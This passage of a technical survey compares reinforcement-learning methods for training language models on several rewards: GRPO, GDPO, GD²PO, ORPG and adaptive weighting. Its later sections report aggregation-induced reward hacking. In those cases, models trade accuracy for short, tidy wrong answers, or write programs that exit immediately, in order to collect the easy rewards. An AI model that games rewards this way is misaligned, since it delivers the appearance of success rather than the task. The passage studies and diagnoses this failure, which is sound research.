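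The same holds for every group with two equally weighted yes/no rewards. GRPO gives no signal only if neither reward varies within the group or one reward is the exact opposite of the other, and the sum under GDPO is zero only in those same groups. GDPO is also subject to the 1/√N dilution, because its first step gives N independent rewards equal variance.

What GDPO does change is the weight of each reward within a group. Suppose one of four answers is correct and two others are well formatted:

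| Answer | Correct | Format | GRPO advantage | GDPO, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

GRPO treats the first three answers alike because their totals are equal. GDPO favours the correct one because fewer answers were correct than well formatted. This helps if the rarer success is also more important, but it means GDPO no longer maximizes the plain sum of the rewards. GDPO also gives more weight to rare failures. If 15 of 16 answers have the right format, the remaining answer scores −3.75 on that reward.

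Liu, Dong and colleagues support GDPO partly by counting the distinct sets of advantages that each method can produce. GDPO produces many more, but adding random numbers would also raise the count without improving the signal, so the case for GDPO depends on experiments. The comparisons that follow give every reward equal weight, although Liu, Dong and colleagues also tried unequal weights and conditional rewards, and other methods adapt the weights during training.

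### GDPO on tools, mathematics and code

The first experiment trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct to call software tools. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3, depending on how well the tool names, parameter names and values matched the correct ones. Training ran for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four answers per question. The table gives results on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a test of tool use, averaged over five training runs.

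| Model and method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B, untrained | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

The third row shows results for a simpler remedy, used in some versions of GRPO, which is to subtract the mean but not divide by the standard deviation. Totals of (0, 1) then give (−0.5, 0.5), and totals of (0, 2) give (−1, 1). The correctness reward rose about as high in training as it did with GDPO, but the model never learned the format. This may be partly because the two rewards have different ranges. When all four answers are equally correct, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges a difference in format to the size of any other difference. Without the division, it stays small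 compared with differences in the correctness reward, which can be as large as 6.

The second experiment used competition mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Three models trained for 500 steps with 16 answers per problem. On AIME, a hard competition whose 2024 edition has 30 problems, the results were:

| Model | Measure | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
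|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over length | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over length | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Over length | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

The paper's main accuracy gains, 6.3 points for the smallest model and 2.3 for Qwen3, are relative to GRPO. All three models were still less accurate than before training, although their answers were far shorter. The 6.3-point gain amounts to only about two of the 30 problems.

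Testing three models on five mathematics tests gives 15 comparisons between GDPO and GRPO. GDPO was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equally accurate in one. It had fewer over-length answers in all 15, so the evidence for its advantage is stronger on length than on accuracy. The published scores are averages over 16 answers per problem and do not show how much results vary between training runs.

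The third experiment trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on 24,000 programming problems. One reward was the share of tests the code passed, and another was given for short answers that passed every test. With these two rewards, GDPO's pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks, and the two methods had similar rates of over-length answers.

With a third reward, for code that runs without errors, the two methods' pass rates were within 0.7 points of each other. GDPO's advantage was now on the other rewards. Its rate of over-length answers was 2.7 to 4.1 points lower than the other method's, and its rate of programs with errors was 0.7 to 2.0 points lower. GDPO's pass rate on all four benchmarks was lower than it had been with two rewards. Dilution would produce such a drop, but a single run of each kind cannot establish the cause.

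### What other groups found when they ran GDPO

The results described so far come from the team that invented GDPO, but other teams have since compared it with GRPO. Ye and colleagues at Apple built GDPO into their method for training models to describe images, using three rewards that measured a description's accuracy, how much of a reference description it covered, and the quality of its language. *GD2PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) use GDPO as a baseline for new methods.

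| Team and task | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, image descriptions, three rewards | Accuracy and coverage score | 38.0 | 52.0 |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues, tool use, two rewards, three models | Accuracy | 51.5%, 61.2%, 57.1% | 50.9%, 61.6%, 55.4% |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues, tool use, three rewards, same models | Accuracy | 47.8%, 60.4%, 56.9% | 55.3%, 60.5%, 60.7% |
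| Fang and colleagues, mathematics, two rewards | Accuracy | 60.7% | 59.3% |

The Apple result is by far the largest. On all three of the team's benchmarks, GRPO left the model worse than before training, while GDPO improved it. In the other tests with two rewards, GDPO's accuracy was sometimes below GRPO's, and it did better with three. Chen and colleagues also report an average gain of 2 per cent over GRPO on questions about images, using four reward terms.

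Some of these comparisons come from teams that have built GDPO into their systems and so have a reason to favor it. Others come from teams with newer methods, who have little reason to tune GDPO carefully. The results suggest that separate normalization helps more when there are three or more rewards, or when the rewards vary in different ways. They do not support using it as a safe replacement in every case.

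### Discarding answers on which the rewards disagree

GDPO still adds an answer's advantages together when some are positive and others are negative. Liu, Liu and colleagues argue that training should ignore such answers because they give a muddled signal. Their method, GD²PO, starts with GDPO's separate advantages and applies one of two filters.

The hard filter discards any answer with a positive advantage on one reward and a negative advantage on another. The soft filter measures how much of the signal survives the addition:

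|A₁ + … + A_N| / (|A₁| + … + |A_N|)

This ratio is 1 if all the advantages have the same sign and 0 if they cancel. The filter keeps an answer only if the ratio exceeds a threshold, such as 0.8. GD²PO then multiplies the update for each prompt by the share of its answers that the filter kept.

Both filters discard the only correct answer in the earlier table of four answers. The hard filter discards it because its advantages are 1.5 for correctness and −0.87 for format, and the soft filter discards it because its ratio is 0.27. Both filters also discard the two well-formatted answers. Only the answer that failed on both counts remains, and its update shrinks to a quarter of its size, so the model learns to avoid the worst answer but learns nothing from the correct one.

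The hard filter discards more answers as the number of rewards grows. If each advantage is independently as likely to be positive as negative, the chance that all N have the same sign is 2/2ᴺ. The filter then keeps half the answers with two rewards, a quarter with three and one in 512 with ten. Real rewards often agree more than this, but the training runs with three rewards showed more disagreement early on than those with two. Disagreement between helpfulness and harmlessness persisted throughout training. Discarded answers still have to be generated and scored. Filtering also weakens the updates from prompts on which the rewards conflict, which may be the prompts where the designer most needs the model to learn a compromise.

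Liu, Liu and colleagues tested whether the discarded answers were worth keeping. They ranked the answers to each question by the ratio above, then trained one model on the half with the least conflict and another on the half with the most. The low-conflict model called tools correctly 61.8 per cent of the time, the high-conflict model 60.7 per cent, and GDPO, which used all the answers, 61.6 per cent. The low-conflict half was therefore about as useful as the whole set, though all three scores are close.

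In the main tool-use tests with two rewards, the hard filter beat the better of GRPO and GDPO by 1.5, 1.3 and 1.7 points on three models. Its scores had standard deviations of 4.0, 1.6 and 5.0 points over five runs, so each gain is smaller than the usual variation between runs, although the filter scored higher on all three models. With three rewards, the soft filter did better than the hard one and beat GDPO by 0.5 to 2.1 points.

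With four answers per prompt, filtering raised the average helpfulness and harmlessness score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 5.60 to 5.70. With eight answers per prompt, GDPO without filtering also reached 5.70, and filtering added only 0.02. In this test, a larger group gave much of the same benefit as filtering, but the model had to generate twice as many answers.

### Combining the gradients

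The last option is to keep the rewards apart until each has produced its own gradient. Two gradients conflict if their dot product is negative, and projection then removes the opposing part:

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂

The same formula with the subscripts swapped gives g₂′, and the model then moves along g₁′ + g₂′.

If a model has two parameters and the gradients of its two rewards are g₁ = (3, 0) and g₂ = (−0.6, 0.8), the plain sum is (2.4, 0.8). The dot product of this sum with each gradient estimates how fast that reward changes, which is 7.2 for the first and −0.8 for the second. The second reward falls because the first gradient is larger. Projecting each original gradient to remove its component along the other gives (1.92, 1.44) and (0, 0.8), which add up to (1.92, 2.24). The rates become 5.76 and 0.64, so both rewards rise.

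When the two gradients have equal length, however, projection lengthens their sum without changing its direction. Projection can therefore keep a reward with a larger gradient from overwhelming the other, but it cannot produce a new compromise when the gradients are equally long.

ORPG, which Fang and colleagues published in September 2026, uses this projection when the two rewards have equal priority. If one has priority, ORPG leaves that reward's gradient unchanged and projects only the other gradient. In the example, giving the first reward priority produces the step (3, 0.8). The first reward then rises at a rate of 9, as it would if the model trained on it alone, and the second falls at a rate of 1.16.

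The gradients usually do not conflict, but one can still be much longer than the other and dominate the sum, so ORPG also balances compatible gradients. It computes a second sum after replacing each gradient's length with the square root of that length, which turns a ratio of 9 to 1 into 3 to 1. It then mixes at most a quarter of this second sum into the original, and less when the gradients point in different directions.

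Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to be helpful and harmless, treating the two goals as equally important. Separately, they trained it on mathematics, prioritizing correctness over length. They also removed parts of ORPG to see which mattered. Each row averages three training runs.

| Method | Helpful | Harmless | Mathematics | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.11 | 6.41 | 60.7% | 1,568 |
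| GDPO | 5.17 | 6.44 | 59.3% | 1,392 |
| GD²PO, hard filter | 5.17 | 6.46 | 60.3% | 1,456 |
| Plain sum of gradients | 5.19 | 6.70 | 66.0% | 2,400 |
| Projection only | 5.21 | 6.71 | 66.2% | 2,448 |
| Balancing only | 5.56 | 6.86 | 65.5% | 2,457 |
| Full ORPG | 5.59 | 6.90 | 66.7% | 2,554 |

Projection explains little of ORPG's lead. In the projection-only run on helpfulness and harmlessness, the two gradients never conflicted, so projection changed nothing, and the small difference between that run and the plain sum can only be chance. Balancing accounts for most of the gain on those two rewards. But the same reward models supplied the training rewards and the final scores, so the results cannot show whether the model learned to exploit the reward models' mistakes.

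In mathematics, the plain sum of gradients already beats GRPO by more than 5 points. Adding gradients instead of advantages should make little difference, because both give the same first update after each batch of answers and differ later only through clipping. The gain more likely comes from how Fang and colleagues computed the length advantage. They compared lengths only among correct answers and set the advantage to zero for wrong ones, so a wrong answer gained nothing by being short. The baselines used the same rewards but did not compute the length advantage this way.

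ORPG's lead also depends on the limit on answer length. It led when answers could run to 8,192 tokens, but when Fang and colleagues cut the same answers off at 2,048 tokens, it scored 47.0 per cent and the three baselines scored between 51.1 and 52.3. At the longer limit, the untrained model scored 65.5 per cent with 3,165 tokens per answer, so ORPG was slightly more accurate with about a fifth fewer tokens.

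Separate gradients also need more memory and computation, because the learner must calculate and store one for each reward. The mathematics run took about 175 hours of H200 GPU time, about 60 per cent of which was spent updating the model.

So far, ORPG handles only two rewards. Its balancing rule extends to more if someone supplies the mixing weight, but its projection rule is harder to extend because removing one conflict can create another. Suppose the gradients are (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (1, −2). The first has a dot product of −1 with the second, so they conflict, and a dot product of 1 with the third, so they don't. Projecting the first off the second changes it to (0.5, 0.5), which conflicts with the third because their dot product is −0.5.

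## Detecting and correcting training in which easy rewards displace the important one

A language model's total reward can rise while the model gets worse at the task that matters most. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, a study by Yuan, Fan and colleagues from September 2026, follows one such case. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 10,000 mathematics problems using GRPO, with eight answers per problem and three equally weighted rewards:

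- Accuracy pays 1 if the final answer matches the reference.
- Format pays 1 if the response is a reasoning block followed by an answer block, with nothing else around them.
- Length pays 1 up to 2,800 tokens, then falls steadily to 0 at 3,000 tokens, where generation stops.

Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The rest of the total, which comes from format and length, rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of 2 as the model started to write short, well-formatted wrong answers.

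Reward hacking usually means exploiting a flaw in a reward. Here each reward measured something the designers wanted, and the length reward was no higher for ten tokens than for 2,800. Yuan, Fan and colleagues therefore call the failure aggregation-induced reward hacking.

### How short wrong answers took over

Adding rewards together causes problems when different kinds of answer get the same total. If rewards are listed in the order (accuracy, format, length), a correct answer in the wrong format gets (1, 0, 1), and a wrong answer in the right format gets (0, 1, 1). Both total 2, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. Such ties were probably common early in training, because the untrained model used the required format in fewer than half of its answers on MATH-500, the easiest of the study's three tests.

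A short guess is also safer than a serious attempt at a hard problem. Suppose an attempt earns all three rewards with probability p and otherwise runs out of tokens and earns nothing. Its expected total is 3p, while a short, tidy guess earns at least 2. The attempt has the higher expected total only if p is above 2/3.

As the model guesses more often, correct answers become too rare to reinforce. If the eight answers to a problem are independent, at least 9 per cent of groups contain no correct answer when accuracy is 0.258, and at least 47 per cent when it is 0.090. The true shares are higher if some problems are harder than others. In those groups, every answer gets the same accuracy reward, so that reward has no effect on the update, but the format and length rewards can still change the model. Yuan, Fan and colleagues call the shared totals "profile aliasing" and the way the model later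 gets stuck guessing "shortcut lock-in".

Li, Woo and colleagues also prove that in their two-action example, where equal weights favour the easier reward, GRPO's expected updates lead to the easier reward from any starting policy. They then produced the failure in real models. When they added a reward for answers under 200 tokens, Qwen3-4B learned to write nine-token guesses. It solved 22 per cent of problems at least once in four attempts, compared with 63 per cent after training on correctness alone. In a programming test, they rewarded programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did. The smaller of their two main models, Qwen3-1.7B, learned to write programs that exit immediately, and it solved none of the problems.

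However, an early drop in accuracy can be temporary. When Liu, Dong and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B on correctness and length, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps and correctness fell. Correctness then recovered under both GRPO and GDPO, but it recovered more under GDPO. Their 4,000-token limit left room for real reasoning on many problems.

### What the average score hides

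Yuan, Fan and colleagues tested two models on MATH-500 and problems from two competitions, AMC and the harder AIME. The table gives average scores out of 100 across the three tests. The adaptive weights are the remedy they propose.

| Model and weights | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, untrained | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
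| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, untrained | 8.5 | 19.9 | 68.5 | 32.3 |
| Fixed equal weights | 15.9 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 70.5 |
| Adaptive weights | 18.6 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 71.0 |

Fixed weights raised Qwen3's mean across the three scores by 29 points, almost 9 more than adaptive weights did, but the model lost a third of its math accuracy. A designer who watched only the mean would have chosen the model that was worse at math.

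DeepSeek-Math, by contrast, nearly doubled its accuracy with fixed weights. Its accuracy was much lower to begin with, so it had less room to fall, and learning to present answers properly may also have helped. Equal weights can therefore work, although this model's accuracy on AIME fell from below 1 per cent to zero.

Splitting Qwen3's results by test shows two separate problems. On MATH-500, the model with adaptive weights has the higher mean of the three scores, 90.8 against 88.4, so training with fixed weights missed a policy that scored higher on its own objective. On AMC, the model with fixed weights leads by 73.2 to 70.6, and on AIME by 64.6 to 38.8. Long attempts at hard problems often hit the token limit and lose the format and length rewards too, so on those problems the averaged reward itself favours giving up.

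### Raising the weight of a reward that lags

The remedy of Yuan, Fan and colleagues, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection or AMRP, recalculates the weights during training. For each reward i it keeps a running mean μᵢ, a running standard deviation σᵢ and the latest change in the mean, Δᵢ. With μ̄ as the average of the means, and leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the priority of reward i is

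Uᵢ = softplus(kₛ(μ̄ − μᵢ)) × (1 + λσᵢ/μᵢ) × softplus(−kₚΔᵢ)

where softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ), a smooth function that is always positive and rises with x. The three factors are large for a reward that lags behind the others, varies a lot for its size, or has stopped improving. AMRP then scales the priorities so that the weights average 1.

Suppose the mean reward is 0.2 for accuracy and 0.9 for both format and length, and none of these means is changing. If all three are yes/no rewards, their standard deviations are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. With the study's usual settings (kₛ = kₚ = 5 and λ = 1), accuracy gets a weight of about 2.73 and the other two get about 0.14 each. A correct answer that earns the length reward but not the format reward then totals 2.87, while a wrong answer that earns both format and length rewards totals 0.27.

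Fixed weights that favored accuracy helped much less. With weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 each for format and length, Qwen3's accuracy reached 45.9. Under those weights, a correct answer that fails on both format and length scores 1.5, the same as a wrong answer that satisfies both. Starting from the same weights and letting AMRP change them raised accuracy to 57.4.

The method also helped when models answered questions from retrieved passages, with one reward for correctness and another for citations. Yuan, Fan and colleagues describe one failure in which the passages contained the answer, "Rob Davies", but the model wrote a fluent, properly cited description of a government department without naming him. Averaged over two question sets, AMRP raised Qwen3's correctness from 38.4 with fixed weights to 43.7, and its citation score from 63.7 to 74.6. For Llama-3.1-8B, correctness rose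 from 37.4 to 65.7. Most of this gain came from one set of 200 questions, on which an automatic judge checked the claims.

In open-ended conversation, where the rewards were helpfulness, correctness and coherence, AMRP raised scores by only about half a point on either model. These rewards tend to rise together, so there was little imbalance to correct. The scores came from the same reward model used in training.

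The results come from single training runs, and the advantage over fixed weights is more secure than the advantage over no training. Across the settings that Yuan, Fan and colleagues tried for Qwen3 in mathematics, accuracy ranged from 54.5 to 60.7, and the reported result is the best of these. All the settings were far above the 37.5 reached with fixed weights, but two fell below the untrained model's 55.9. The test of the third factor also suggests a lot of random variation. Removing the factor lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, although its effect on priorities is small. If a reward's running mean falls by 0.02 in one step, which is large for a smoothed average, the factor raises that reward's priority by only about 7 per cent.

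AMRP's main drawback is that the objective changes during training. Totals of 1.8 at step 50 and step 100 come from different weights, so the curve of the total no longer measures progress. The final policy does not maximize any reward the designer wrote down, and the guarantees for a fixed average don't apply to it. Two runs of the same program can also end up with different weights.

The rule also doesn't take into account which reward is important. If formatting lagged, it would protect formatting from accuracy. Under GRPO, changing a weight has no effect in some of the groups where a change is most needed. If none of four answers is correct and two earn a format reward of weight w, dividing by the standard deviation cancels w, so the format reward has its full effect however small w is. Li, Woo and colleagues give this as one reason a low fixed weight fails on hard problems, and the same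 arithmetic applies to adaptive weights.

### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

A conditional reward removes the payment for a tidy wrong answer altogether. The easy reward counts only if the important one reaches a threshold t:

r̃_easy = r_easy if r_important ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

If correctness and length each earn a reward of 0 or 1, and only correct answers can earn the length reward, a wrong answer totals 0, a correct long answer 1 and a correct short answer 2. *Think Right* (2025) also gives its length reward only to correct answers. In an initial experiment, simply favouring shorter answers drastically reduced accuracy, so the method adds a soft bonus for answers longer than the median.

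Liu, Dong and colleagues compared conditioning with the more familiar remedy of weighting the important reward more heavily. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics with a correctness weight of 1 and four different length weights. Each cell gives the average accuracy on five tests, then the percentage of answers over 4,000 tokens. Before this training, the model's average accuracy was 68.0%, and 54.2% of its answers were over 4,000 tokens.

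| Length weight | GRPO, plain | GDPO, plain | GRPO, conditional | GDPO, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 68.3, 0.9 | 68.8, 0.2 | 68.3, 10.7 | 70.4, 4.9 |
| 0.75 | 67.8, 1.0 | 68.7, 0.5 | 70.0, 14.6 | 70.4, 12.1 |
| 0.5 | 68.7, 0.9 | 68.6, 0.5 | 70.4, 17.1 | 70.8, 12.3 |
| 0.25 | 68.8, 2.1 | 69.3, 1.6 | 70.6, 20.2 | 71.2, 13.8 |

Cutting the weight of the plain length reward to a quarter barely changed the results. Conditioning the reward at full weight raised GDPO's accuracy by 1.6 points but did not improve GRPO's. With conditioning in place, lowering the weight produced more long answers and slightly higher accuracy, as expected. On AIME, conditioning raised GDPO's accuracy from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, above the untrained model's 55.4, but also raised the share of over-length answers from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent.

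The weight still matters because conditioning the length reward on correctness does not put correctness strictly first. Suppose a short attempt at a problem is correct with probability pₛ and a long attempt with probability pₗ. With a length weight of w, the short attempt has an expected reward of pₛ(1 + w) and the long one pₗ. At w = 1, the model can increase its expected reward by shortening its answers even if it loses almost half its accuracy. At w = 0.25, shortening increases the expected reward only if the model loses less than a fifth of its accuracy.

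Li, Woo and colleagues use nearly the same reward. Their version gives 0 for a wrong answer, ½ for a correct one and 1 for a correct answer that also earns the easy reward. GRPO is unaffected by the overall scale, so this is the conditional reward at w = 1. They prove that the conditional reward leads to the action that favours correctness for any positive weight. In their example, both actions earn the two rewards together equally often, so shortening answers never lowers accuracy while increasing how often both rewards are earned.

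In their tests with the 200-token limit, Qwen3-4B solved 58 per cent of problems within four attempts, close to the 63 per cent it reached when trained on correctness alone, and its answers were 44 per cent shorter. In another test, they rewarded negative final answers, which are right for only about 5 per cent of problems. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for a negative answer, Qwen3-4B still solved 62 per cent of problems, but Qwen3-1.7B solved only 4 per cent. The conditional reward kept Qwen3-1.7B at 49 per cent.

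Some rewards give partial credit and have no natural threshold. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) multiplies the rewards instead. When correctness is yes/no, this is the same as conditioning, and when the score is continuous, the length signal grows as quality improves. Luv Verma's *What Broke & Why* uses a similar smooth gate for its search agent. It multiplies the bonuses and penalties for behaviour by f/(1 + e⁻ᶠ), where f is the correctness score. This factor rises from 0 at f = 0 to 0.31 at f = 0.5 and 0.73 at f = 1.

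The smooth gate is useful because it gives a nearly correct answer some credit for good behaviour. Verma argues for it on the grounds that it keeps the reward differentiable, but this doesn't matter in GRPO, which uses only the reward's value. A side effect to watch for is that the gate also removes the penalties when the answer is completely wrong, so the agent loses no reward for making a dozen useless searches.

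### When correct answers are too rare

Conditioning easy rewards on correctness removes them from wrong answers, where they were sometimes the only signal. If 1 per cent of answers are correct, a group of eight contains a correct one only about 8 per cent of the time. When every other reward depends on correctness, the model learns nothing from the remaining 92 per cent of groups, not even the format. Verma warns that gating rewards in this way can recreate this "cold start" on a hard task. He suggests training on worked examples first, giving partial credit or starting with easier problems.

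A reward that requires both successes is even sparser. *SIRI* (2025) gives a reward of 1 only if a correct answer appears within a token limit. The paper notes that this works when a group contains a correct answer under the limit and others that exceed it. If all the correct answers are too long, they get the same 0 as the wrong ones. In tests by Li, Woo and colleagues, a reward for the minimum of correctness and negativity could be above zero only on the 5 per cent of problems with negative answers. Under this rule, Qwen3-1.7B stalled at 39 per cent and Qwen3-4B collapsed to 5 per cent.

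So it helps to make only the competing reward conditional. The designer can keep the reward for correctness unconditional, and can keep rewarding format separately until the model has learned it, as long as well-formatted wrong answers don't become more common.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

A designer who suspects that an easy reward has taken over can check in this order:

1. **Log every reward separately, along with answer length.** Include a test on questions outside the training set. Verma's search agent had a training reward of about 0.50 while its exact-match score on held-out questions fell from about 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. He first suspected that answers were being cut off, but doubling the length limit did not prevent another collapse.
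2. **Count the reward profiles.** Three yes/no rewards have eight possible profiles. Averages alone are not enough: if accuracy and format both average 0.5, the same half of the answers may earn both rewards, or no answer may. A growing share of (0, 1, 1) is the warning sign in the mathematics example. The designer should also count the groups that contain no correct answer.
3. **Compare each task with its specialist and with the untrained model.** The untrained model shows whether training did harm, as it did to Qwen3. The specialist shows how much was possible, and the total shortfall over all tasks limits the loss on any one of them. Yuan, Fan and colleagues did not train a model on accuracy alone, so their 60.7 may still be well short of what Qwen3 could reach. Short specialist runs can also give an early warning. Li, Woo and colleagues trained on each reward alone for 300 steps, and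 in mathematics the easy rewards moved the model 2.8 to 23 times as far from its starting point, per token, as correctness did.
4. **Rerun without the suspect reward.** *How2Everything* (2026) reports such a comparison for models that write step-by-step instructions. Without the length reward, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 43.5 to 54.4, but its answers grew from 98 to 130 tokens, against an average of 97 in the reference answers. The rerun measures what the length reward costs. Whether shorter instructions are worth 11 points is for the designer to decide, and some of the gain may come from a scorer that favours longer answers.
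5. **Score the failed model and the best alternative on the original total.** If the failed model scores higher, the objective is at fault, and more training will not help. The designer needs a conditional reward, different weights or a required minimum. If the alternative scores higher, training missed a better policy. The signal is then the likely cause if few groups contain both right and wrong answers, or if right and wrong answers often share a total. Larger groups, easier problems or separate normalization may help. If the groups do separate right from wrong and training still fails, the remaining suspect is the optimiser, including its step size, its clipping and plain bad luck in one run.

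Qwen3's mathematics results show why the last step needs some judgement. With the same fixed weights, changing the algorithm from GRPO to GDPO recovered 15 points of accuracy, from 37.5 to 52.5. But the mean of the three scores was 75.4 for GRPO and 74.9 for GDPO, so the averaged reward slightly favours the less accurate model. A better algorithm may happen to find the more accurate model, but the objective would have to change for training to favour it.
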